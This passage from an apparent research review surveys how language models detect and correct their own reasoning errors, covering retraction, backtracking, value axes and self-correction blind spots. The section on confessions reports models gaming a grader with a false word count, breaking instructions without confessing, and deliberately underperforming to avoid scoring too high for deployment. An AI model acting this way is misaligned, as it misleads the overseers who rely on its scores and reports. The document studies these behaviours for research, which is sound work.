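These rates are hard to reconcile with the results for DEER, which also stops on confidence but left that same model's average accuracy almost unchanged in the main comparison (57.9 percent against 58.0). The difference is probably due partly to where each method checks. The analysis forces an answer after every step, so a confident wrong guess has many chances to trigger an exit. DEER, as Wang and colleagues describe it, checks only when words such as "wait" appear. PUMA's results support this explanation, since its accuracy fell by 4.1 points when it checked trial answers at every step instead of only after repetition.

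*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that further reasoning would have fixed far fewer errors. Its system accepted an intermediate answer and cancelled the remaining reasoning on 369 of 768 questions, which cut the average time by 34 percent. Of the accepted answers, 25 were wrong, and more reasoning would have fixed two of them. Stopping early reduced the total number of right answers from 654 to 652, which implies that continuing would not have turned any of the accepted right answers into wrong ones. The difference in fixes may be due to easier questions, since this system got about 85 percent of them right.

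Estimates of how often further reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one vary just as widely. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every line of reasoning and counted the traces that reached the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Two text-only models did this on 20 to 22 percent of GPQA questions and 33 percent of AIME 2025 problems.

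These figures probably overstate the damage, because a single right guess anywhere in the trace counts as reaching the answer. The standard version of GPQA offers four options per question, so five independent random guesses would include the right one 76 percent of the time, and one model's GPQA traces averaged 126 lines. Caldarella and colleagues reply that on questions with images, models lost right answers more often when they had to write their own answer than when they chose from a list (24 percent against 11 percent). If lucky guessing were the only cause, the rate would be higher when models chose from a list, but the free-form questions may have been harder.

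An example from Liu and Wang shows how tentative a "reached" answer can be. When they asked a model who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, it wrote "I don't know, Moira Kelly? No, that doesn't sound right" and later settled on Julie Kavner. Kelly is correct, and Liu and Wang count this as a right answer that the model later revised, though it reads more like a passing guess.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses a better test. It starts from points where the model's immediate answer is right and samples four new continuations from each. All four kept the right answer at 348 of 379 points, and two or more lost it at only 13. Twelve of the points came from traces that had originally ended wrong. New continuations from those 12 kept the right answer only 48 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent elsewhere. So the model rarely loses a right answer by reasoning further, but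 from a few points it does so about half the time.

Stopping once the answer is stable doesn't reliably prevent a model from reaching the right answer and then ending on a wrong one. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped traces on image questions after the answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 lines, but the share of questions with this kind of error rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent. Some traces go from right to wrong and back to right, and stopping during the wrong stretch prevents the model from recovering.

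### Reading a middle layer

A prediction can also change within a single forward pass. Normally the last layer's hidden state goes through a normalisation step and then a matrix W, which gives the token scores. To read an earlier prediction, researchers apply the same two operations to the hidden state h_ℓ from a middle layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Softmax converts the scores at layer ℓ into next-token probabilities, p_ℓ. A layer-wise exit rule stops the computation when p_ℓ is confident enough and uses that layer's prediction. *Think Just Enough* (2025) names DeeBERT and CALM as layer-level exit methods. The DRIFT probe also reads a middle layer, but it predicts whether the answer will be correct rather than the next token.

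In the earlier example, the model drops the carry in 27 + 48 and writes 6 as the tens digit instead of 7. Suppose the middle-layer readout gives 7 a probability of 0.60 and 6 a probability of 0.30, while the last layer gives them 0.08 and 0.90. If the model had exited at the middle layer, before later layers overturned the right digit, it would probably have written 7. The layers disagree before the sampler draws a token, so their disagreement could also be used to detect the error before it appears in the text.

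One such case doesn't show that the network had worked out the right answer and then lost it. The readout can be noisy because middle layers may hold information in a form that W doesn't read properly. A network with dozens of layers also gives the right digit many chances to lead briefly by luck, just as counting every forced guess in a trace does. In other sums, the later layers may add the carry, so an early exit would turn a right digit into a wrong one.

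The readout can also miss information, because the matrix W shows only what is already in the form the network uses for output. A trained probe, like Sun and colleagues' probes for arithmetic, can find information in other forms. David cites Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model's hidden states can rank the right answer highest while the model systematically fails to write it. To show that the later layers cause such errors, researchers would have to skip or replace those layers and check that this fixes wrong answers without spoiling right ones.

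## Noticing an error after it has been written

After a wrong token, the later forward passes give the model another chance to register the error, or a first chance if the sampler caused it. Ordinary chat models mostly miss it. They rarely lower their stated confidence after a mistake, and they correct a planted mistake far more often in a user's message than in their own reply. Models trained to reason at length do much better, at least on planted errors.

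### Confidence after a wrong step

The simplest way to test whether a model has noticed a mistake is to ask how sure it is. Theron ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B), having each model append two confidence percentages to every reasoning step. The models made 15,200 attempts at grade-school and competition mathematics problems. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15 to 85 percent of its attempts, so most of the errors were ones the model could have avoided. Claude Opus 5.5, which was given a reference solution but not the percentages, then located the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions. On a benchmark where people had marked the errors, it picked the exact step 85 percent of the time.

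The second column below gives the model's average confidence, at the first wrong step, that its whole solution so far was correct. The AUROC measures how well low confidence identifies steps from the first error onwards, comparing only steps with the same step number. The last two columns come from a second experiment, explained below.

| Model | Confidence at first wrong step | AUROC | Wrong solutions corrected, 95% → 10% | Right solutions kept, 95% → 10% |
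|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 0.537 | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 0.561 | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.525 | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

Confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7 percent of Llama's first wrong steps, and at no more than 1.6 percent of such steps for the other models. Even Llama's drops are weak evidence of an error, because its confidence fell by that much at 4.1 percent of comparable steps in correct solutions.

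These models also gave a whole solution about the same percentage as its latest step, so the percentages did not reflect how doubt accumulates across steps. If a model gives each of five steps a 95 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier steps are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

In the second experiment, Theron tested whether the models would respond to doubt supplied by someone else. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, set both percentages to either 95 or 10, and let the model continue. Setting them to 10 raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer by 3.7 to 22.5 points, though Phi-4's large gain rests on only 25 problems. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its earlier steps whenever its confidence in the whole solution was below 50 percent. With this instruction and both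 percentages set to 10, Qwen and Phi-4 each corrected about 38 percent of the wrong solutions.

When Theron inserted the same tag after a correct step, fewer continuations stayed correct. The largest drop was for Llama with the extra instruction, from 76.2 to 53.4 percent.

The tag doesn't seem to help a model notice the error. With the extra instruction, Llama wrote words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3 percent of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7 percent after a right one. For Phi-4 the figure was 83.5 percent in both cases. The models reconsidered because the number was low, and it made almost no difference whether the step was wrong.

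Inserting doubt is therefore only worthwhile if some other detector decides where to put it. The detector's alarms have to be right more often than

break-even precision = loss on right steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on right steps)

For Llama with the extra instruction, the loss is 22.8 points and the gain is 15.9, so at least 59 percent of alarms must be correct. The minimum is about 21 percent for Phi-4 and 81 percent for Mistral. False alarms also accumulate over a solution. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of correct steps and the first error is in the sixth step, it has a 23 percent chance of interrupting at least once before the error.

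Theron didn't examine hidden states or token probabilities, so the errors may have been decodable even though the stated confidence didn't reflect them, as Yuan and colleagues found in another small model. Theron also never asked the models to check their own steps in a separate prompt, where they might have done better than they did while writing.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached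 the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message, not the share of its own errors that it misses. A model that recovers from 60 percent of errors in a user's message and 21 percent of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 percent. The tests ranged from trivial questions to long mathematical solutions, and another test on logic and object tracking gave a similar average. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

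The models clearly had the knowledge in many cases, since they could use it when the error came from the user. But the two versions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after its own wrong answer, as it does in the 1 + 1 example. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation.

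An experiment on hidden states has the same ambiguity. Tsui computed the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at the last token of the error. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along this difference, towards the user-message version, made the model correct more of the errors in its own reply. The shift also worked on problem sets that Tsui hadn't used to compute it, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. When the shift towards the user-message version was very large, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before making its correction, as if it were now answering a message from the user.

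Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error was much simpler and worked better. In Tsui's tests, it shrank the average blind spot by 89.3 percent and raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, from 11.7 to 86.8 percent. "Wait" also seems to work through a different mechanism, because it barely moved the hidden states of the two models tested along the direction that separates the two versions.

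Every item in this benchmark contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Theron's low-confidence tags caused substantial losses on correct steps, and prompting the model to reconsider with a word like "Wait" could do the same.

Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it probably is. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each one in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The sample excludes errors the models had already corrected, so it is harder than average. Still, the result suggests that models would miss most of their surviving errors even if the errors came from someone else. A model that dropped the carry in 27 + 48 may well drop it again when it checks the sum.

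### Retraction

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models' own errors. They asked three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions that often produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such separate questions contradicted it, so in principle the model had enough information to reject it. Then they put the answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue.

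A retraction is a model's unprompted statement that its answer is wrong. The models retracted between 11 and 26 percent of their wrong answers to questions like the one above. When asked to name the child of a given parent, they retracted at most 15 percent, and one model retracted 1.5 percent. When they did retract an answer, it was wrong 77 to 99 percent of the time.

To find out why retraction is so rare, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right answers to general-knowledge questions and wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They then applied it to each model's hidden state just after the model's own answer. The probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. On this reading, the model usually fails to retract because it represents the answer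 as true at that moment, even though it can state the contradicting fact in another conversation.

Orgad and colleagues' probes detected models' own factual errors better than Yang and Jia's probe did, but they were trained on errors by the same model, while Yang and Jia's was trained on another model's wrong answers. A model's hidden states may therefore contain evidence of an error that a probe can decode, while the model's decision to retract depends on a different signal.

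Yang and Jia showed that this signal affects whether models retract an answer. They steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, only at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70 percent of all their answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions almost to zero.

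Like Theron's tag, though, steering towards "wrong" doesn't make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one test, Llama retracted 97 percent of its wrong answers, but only about half of the answers it retracted were wrong. About half of all its answers in the test were wrong, so it must have retracted nearly all the right ones too.

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama wrote a full stop or ended its reply immediately after 74 percent of its answers to questions like the one about politicians. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue the sentence, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26 to 57 percent. The same change made no real difference on the parent questions.

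Steering still had a large effect after Yang and Jia added "is", so it must do more than stop the model from ending its sentence. To find out what else it does, they used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another. Attention has weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and value vectors, which carry the information it takes from those tokens. Copying the weights from a steered run into an unsteered one raised Llama's retraction rate for wrong answers to the politician-type questions from 57 percent to only 59 percent. Copying the value vectors raised it to 98 percent. Steering therefore works mainly by changing the information the model takes from the answer at later tokens, rather than how much it draws on the answer.

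Training can improve the signal itself. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to endorse its right answers and reject its wrong ones, it rejected 85 percent of its wrong answers on the same type of question, though the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent. The original probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better in the fine-tuned model, so the training seems to have changed how the model represents its answers as well as the phrases it uses. A method that takes less compute, steering the model only when a separate probe classifies the answer as wrong, raised retraction of wrong answers from 26 to 74 percent, and 81 percent of the retractions were justified.

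### Checking before the sum is finished

A model can compute the right result and still approve a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation based on where in the network the computing and the checking take place. They had four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid.

| Worked solution | Do the two results match? | Usual verdict |
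|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | No | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | No | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | Yes | Valid, although it is wrong |

For each problem, a model had to accept the correct solution and reject the faulty one. When the two results differed, the smallest general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got about 60 percent of problems right, and the other three got 86 to 99 percent right. When the same wrong number appeared twice, Qwen got only 12 percent right, and the other models also had serious difficulty.

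Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to a small set of attention heads (the separate units that make up each layer's attention) in the lower and middle layers. These "consistency heads", as the researchers call them, respond strongly when the digits of the two results match, but their response doesn't depend on whether 5 + 8 is 16. To test the heads' influence, the researchers used activation patching. They ran Qwen on a solution with 16 in both places, but replaced the output of six consistency heads with their output from a solution whose results didn't match. Qwen then detected far more of the errors. Replacing the output of six other randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

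All four models could complete 5 + 8 correctly when they had to produce the result themselves. But a probe could recover the correct result only from layers above the consistency heads. Attention at a given layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by that depth. A correct 13 that forms near the top of the network is therefore unavailable to a check in the middle layers, even when the model processes the next token.

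To bridge this gap, the researchers took Qwen's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81 points. It didn't noticeably reduce accuracy when only the first result was wrong, so the added information seems to supplement the existing check without overwriting it.

If this account is right, it may help explain why it helps to make a model continue. A model that redoes the sum in writing puts 13 into the text, where early layers can compare it with 16. But nobody has tested this link directly. The evidence for the mechanism comes from small models, single-digit additions and solutions the researchers supplied. Larger models may check their work differently.

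### When the error is somebody else's text

In many experiments on self-correction, including Tsui's main one, researchers insert an error into a model's reply and treat what the model writes next as a response to its own mistake. This assumes that the model can't tell inserted errors from its own. If it can, it might correct the inserted ones more readily, and the experiments would then overestimate self-correction.

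Some models do react to text they didn't write. In the planted-word experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Claude models usually disowned the word, but did so less often if the researcher had injected its concept beforehand. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the right concept after the word, didn't have the same effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The paper stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

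*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, measures how often models recognise longer insertions. The researchers collected harmless preferences that a model stated consistently, such as liking indie games more than blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most favourable prompting, it detected 95 percent of the insertions into its reasoning. Only four of the eight models in this experiment did better than chance.

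Models rarely recognized insertions without a prompt. In a separate test on tampered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pointed out a replaced turn while continuing the conversation. Opus 4.5 also sometimes resisted an insertion without flagging it, returning to its own preference in 25 percent of cases where the researchers had altered its reasoning and 28 percent where they had altered an earlier turn.

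The cues that models use to detect text they didn't write may have little to do with errors. Anthropic's models detected the inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rewritten it in a different style, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their own preference. In transcripts of coding agents, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags as evidence that another model had written the text. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded, so a model that disowns a bad step may be reacting to the failure without having recognised who wrote it.

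These findings don't overturn the evidence for the blind spot. Most of the models Tsui tested were older or smaller than Opus 4.5 and probably recognised few insertions. Recognising more would have given them more reason to reject the planted errors, and the measured blind spot would probably have been smaller. The concern is greater for new models, especially when a planted error comes with an unfamiliar writing style or leftover formatting. The preference study can't show how large the problem is, because preferring blockbusters isn't a mistake. Theron, and Yang and Jia, avoided this problem by using errors the models had made themselves, and both studies found that the models rarely reacted to them.

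### Training models to admit lapses

Developers can also train a model to report its failures when asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its answer. A system message instructs it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task during training can therefore keep its reward for the task and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

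OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20 percent of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of those violations.

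In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, apparently to satisfy the grader, and later confessed that the count was wrong. But it had already noted in its reasoning, before starting the letter, that the counts might not be exact. The model was therefore confessing to a shortcut it had registered in advance rather than an error it discovered on rereading.

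When the model failed to confess, it was mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Training for honesty can only make a model disclose errors it has registered, so confessions are better suited to revealing deliberate shortcuts than slips such as a dropped carry in arithmetic.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. But its confessions got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, where it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid scoring too high to be deployed.

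While confessing, the model can use attention to read the hidden states from its original answer, which a separate monitor reading the text can't do. This might help it report things that it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues hadn't yet tested this by comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's. They also point out that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. If an agent deletes the wrong file, confessing at the end of the task won't restore it.

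### What has changed since 2023

Early work on self-correction relied mainly on prompting a model to answer, criticise its answer and then revise it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. They cite Jie Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't improve, and sometimes did worse, after reviewing their own answers to mathematics and general questions.

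Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answer as part of the feedback, which a real user wouldn't have. Others had started from poor first answers that a better prompt would have improved. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data. The main obstacle was producing good feedback, which requires finding the error.

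Theron's results from October 2026 show that this obstacle remains for small models without special training in reasoning. The main change since 2024 is in how developers train models. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training data. The typical example contained none in five ordinary collections of example answers, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two reduced the model's blind spot by 76 percent. More than 98 percent of these examples came from sources outside mathematics, yet the improvement appeared on mathematical problems, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction.

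Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none. On grade-school problems with planted mistakes, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right answer 92 percent of the time when the mistake was in its own reply and 89 percent when it was in the user's message. The Llama model it was built from had a blind spot of 69 percent on the same problems. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12 percent of planted errors with its reasoning mode off and 84 percent with it on.

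The negative results of 2023 and 2024 therefore don't apply to current reasoning models, which often correct themselves without being asked. But Tsui measured the improvement on planted errors, and these models still leave many of their own mistakes uncorrected, as the single-step failures in Subhnil and colleagues' Qwen3 traces show.

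## What happens just before a model backtracks

Reasoning models often write "wait" and then redo a step or try another approach. The model computes the probability of "wait" in the forward pass before the word appears, so anything that made the word likely, including any representation of an error, was already in the hidden states one token earlier.

Random sampling also affects whether a model backtracks. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable "wait" was as the first word of a new paragraph in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The probability averaged 15 percent in traces that ended with a right answer and 26 percent in traces that ended with a wrong one. At a probability of 20 percent, the same hidden states lead to "wait" in only one run out of five. Some backtracking may therefore begin when the sampler happens to pick "wait",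 and the word then prompts the model to look for a mistake, as it does when an experimenter appends it.

### A direction that triggers backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the cause of backtracking in the hidden states that come before it. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, along with the base model it was built from. The reasoning model wrote 300 traces, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then computed a direction:

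v = (mean hidden state shortly before backtracking) − (mean hidden state overall)

To test a direction, they steered the model with it and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". They tried many token windows for the first mean. At layer 10, the best window ran from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, and directions from this window worked better than those from the backtracking tokens themselves.

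The window usually covers the start of the previous sentence. In the earlier sign-error example, a model might write "Putting x = −13 back into the equation gives 23, not 3. Wait". The window ends before the 23, so the hidden states in it can't be a reaction to reading that number. They might reflect doubt about −13 or only that the model has started a check, and an average over many traces can't distinguish the two.

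Steering with this direction made the reasoning model backtrack much more. A direction computed from the base model's hidden states as it processed the same traces worked about as well. The two directions were similar (their cosine similarity was 0.74, where 1 means identical), but neither ever made the base model backtrack. The base model already represents something that can cue backtracking, and training on reasoning seems to have taught the model to act on it.

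The direction does more than make the word "wait" likely. Ward and colleagues computed the direct effect of the base model's direction on the token scores and found no significant boost to "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did boost such words but were worse at causing backtracking. Adding random noise also produced some extra "waits", but far fewer than adding the direction did.

The direction does not reliably predict backtracking. It is present throughout the traces, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several cues the model combines. They didn't check whether the step before each backtrack was wrong, so the direction could reflect general doubt or a habit of checking rather than a registered error.

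Counting words like "wait" is an imperfect measure of backtracking. The researchers judged about 83 percent of the sentences containing "wait" to be real backtracking. GPT-4o agreed in 63 percent of cases without steering and 48 percent under the strongest steering, so some of the extra "waits" may not have marked real backtracking.

### Features at the token before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same reasoning model at the last token before "wait". They used a crosscoder, a tool that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. Theirs had 32,768 features, which it learned from the reasoning model and its base model together. They estimated how much each feature contributes to the probability of "wait":

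contribution of a feature = P("wait") − P("wait" with that feature set to zero)

They averaged this over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The features that promote "wait" were mostly active around backtracking and self-checking. The features that suppress it were more varied. Some were active when the model restarted from an earlier step or expressed uncertainty, and others when it was finishing its reasoning or stating a final answer. So the hidden state just before a "wait" can contain information about several possible next moves, including "wait".

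Steering experiments gave mixed support for this. Troitskii and colleagues steered each of the 100 features at ten strengths, but only on one problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening the suppressing features delayed the next "wait" considerably. Strengthening the promoting features was expected to make it come sooner, but instead delayed it slightly, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly. Several promoting features made the model write "wait" repeatedly. Some other features made the model either finish and answer or keep reasoning, depending on the direction of steering.

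They also steered four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of 100 competition mathematics problems. The model had originally solved 81 of them. With any of the three suppressing features, it solved 79 to 84, and these differences are within the noise for a sample of this size. With the promoting feature, it solved 61. All four features made the solutions longer, by 21 to 45 percent at the median. So strengthening a feature that makes "wait" more likely doesn't necessarily help the model find its errors.

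### The value axis

A model might backtrack because it represents, in some general way, how well its current approach is going. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for a similar quantity in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B.

The researchers built their axis from a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and gets only +1 or −1 as feedback. If the rule is to include a dash, the player might first try the past tense and get −1, then try a dash and get +1. From then on, the player gets every paragraph right on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games, with 50 rules, so that the researchers could control when the player discovered the rule.

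Qwen3-8B then read the games. The researchers took the first paragraph after the one in which the player discovered the rule, and compared the hidden states before and after the point where it satisfies the rule:

v = average over games of (mean hidden state after that point − mean hidden state before it)

In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", this is the average for the words after the dash minus the average for the words before it. The player earns the point at the dash, so its prospects improve there. To measure value in other text, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between v and each hidden state, and average it over the tokens of interest.

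On games with 25 new rules, the axis separated the words before and after the crucial point with an AUROC above 0.95. But the "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly measure position. Results on other tasks are more informative.

Researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 AIME problems, then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The value just before its reply predicted whether it would mostly say yes or mostly say no, with an AUROC above 0.75. This predicts the model's opinion of its answer, which may be wrong. Yang and Jia similarly found that retraction followed the model's momentary belief more closely than the facts.

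To study backtracking, Jiang and colleagues collected ten attempts at each AIME problem and searched them for 13 phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "I made a mistake". About 35 percent of the 4,550 attempts contained at least one. These attempts had lower value on average than the others at the same point in the solution. Question difficulty could explain that difference, but value also fell sharply within an attempt around the moment of backtracking, which difficulty could not explain.

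Jiang and colleagues say in one place that the fall in value comes right before the backtracking event and in another that it comes at the event. The difference matters because if value falls at an earlier token, the network registered some kind of trouble before it wrote "wait", but if value falls only at "wait", the network may just be reacting to the word.

Steering provides better evidence that the axis plays a part in the decision. The researchers steered every token at layer 21, in both directions.

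| Behaviour | Steering towards high value | Steering towards low value |
|---|---|---|
| Says its answer will probably be correct | More often | Less often |
| Backtracks on AIME problems | Less often | More often |
| Explains its code | Shorter solutions, with fewer comments | Longer solutions, with rambling comments |

When the researchers instead asked whether the answer was incorrect, the effect on "yes" reversed, so the axis doesn't simply make the model agree. However, they measured how much the model backtracked, but not whether the steps it revisited were wrong. Theron's low-confidence tags made models reconsider right and wrong steps about equally often, and steering towards low value could do the same.

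A low value can also have causes unrelated to error. Jiang and colleagues took 225 correct programs and damaged them in different ways. The axis separated the originals from the damaged versions best when the lines had been shuffled, next best when the variable names had been shortened to single letters, and less well when bugs had been inserted. A program with short variable names still works, so the axis seems to partly reflect how strange the code looks. Questions such as "is Taiwan China?" also gave some of the lowest values among 57,432 user prompts, measured before Qwen3-8B had written anything.

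High value can be misleading too. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model to pick one favourite word from a list. Training raised how often the favourite had the highest value in its list from 21 to 36 percent. When told to use the favourite word in naming their functions and variables, 20 of these versions wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they do when steered towards high value. A variable's name does not affect whether a program works, but using the favourite word apparently made the models act more confidently. If high value also suppresses backtracking in such cases, an irrelevant word could make a model less likely to go back to a real mistake.

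### What "wait" does to the answer

Traces that end in a wrong answer contain more "waits", but the word doesn't always signal a correction. Hwang and colleagues made the model give a trial answer at many points in each trace and tracked the probability of the correct answer. That probability often rose suddenly instead of gradually. They call the largest rise the probability jump, and sort every "wait" by whether it comes before or after the jump.

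A "wait" before the jump often introduces a new idea or objection, as in "Wait, but in this case", while one after the jump usually introduces a double-check of an answer the model has already reached. If that answer was already right and stayed the same, the double-check didn't correct it. The researchers sorted the words by position and didn't check whether the preceding step was wrong, so even a "wait" before the jump may introduce a useful observation rather than respond to an error.

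One comparison used two models built on the same base, one trained on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and the other, s1.1-32B, on only about 1,000. In solutions that reached the right answer, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump as the other model. Only 1.6 percent of s1.1's "waits" before the jump were followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of close to 100 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. In the model trained on more examples, a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely as in s1.1 to be followed by a rise of more than 80 points. Training on so few examples apparently taught s1.1 to write "wait" but was less effective at teaching it when to do so.

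Rates on this measure are low partly because each trace has only one largest jump. If a model writes "wait" ten times before that jump, most of those can't come just before it. A rise after "wait" also doesn't show that the word caused the rise.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports only about three short-lived changes of answer per trace, and Scalena and colleagues observed models rechecking long after the answer had settled. Many "waits" therefore probably leave the answer unchanged.

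Hwang and colleagues also prevented models from using certain words and measured their average accuracy on three benchmarks. They used one group of words that was more common in traces with a correct final answer, such as "therefore", and another that was more common in traces with a wrong one, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively".

| Model | No words blocked | Blocking words common in right traces | Blocking words common in wrong traces |
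|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% |

Blocking words like "wait" lowered accuracy by about four points in the two models with more training, so the words probably help those models rather than cause their errors. They are more common in wrong traces, perhaps because the model writes them when it is struggling. But the differences are small, and one benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single problem there changes the average by about one point.

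### Backtracking without words

Some models can change their answer before they write anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model that repeats the same four layers many times before producing a token. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so its output layers can read the state after any pass. Each readout is therefore the answer the model would give if it stopped there, unlike a middle-layer readout from an ordinary network.

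Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 25 different orders, and read its answer after each of 30 passes. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. Asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

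Such reversals occurred in 32 percent of cases, and 52 percent of them ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a reversal than in the others. The 34 percent must be a relative difference, which would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39 percent. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18 percent, worse than guessing among four options.

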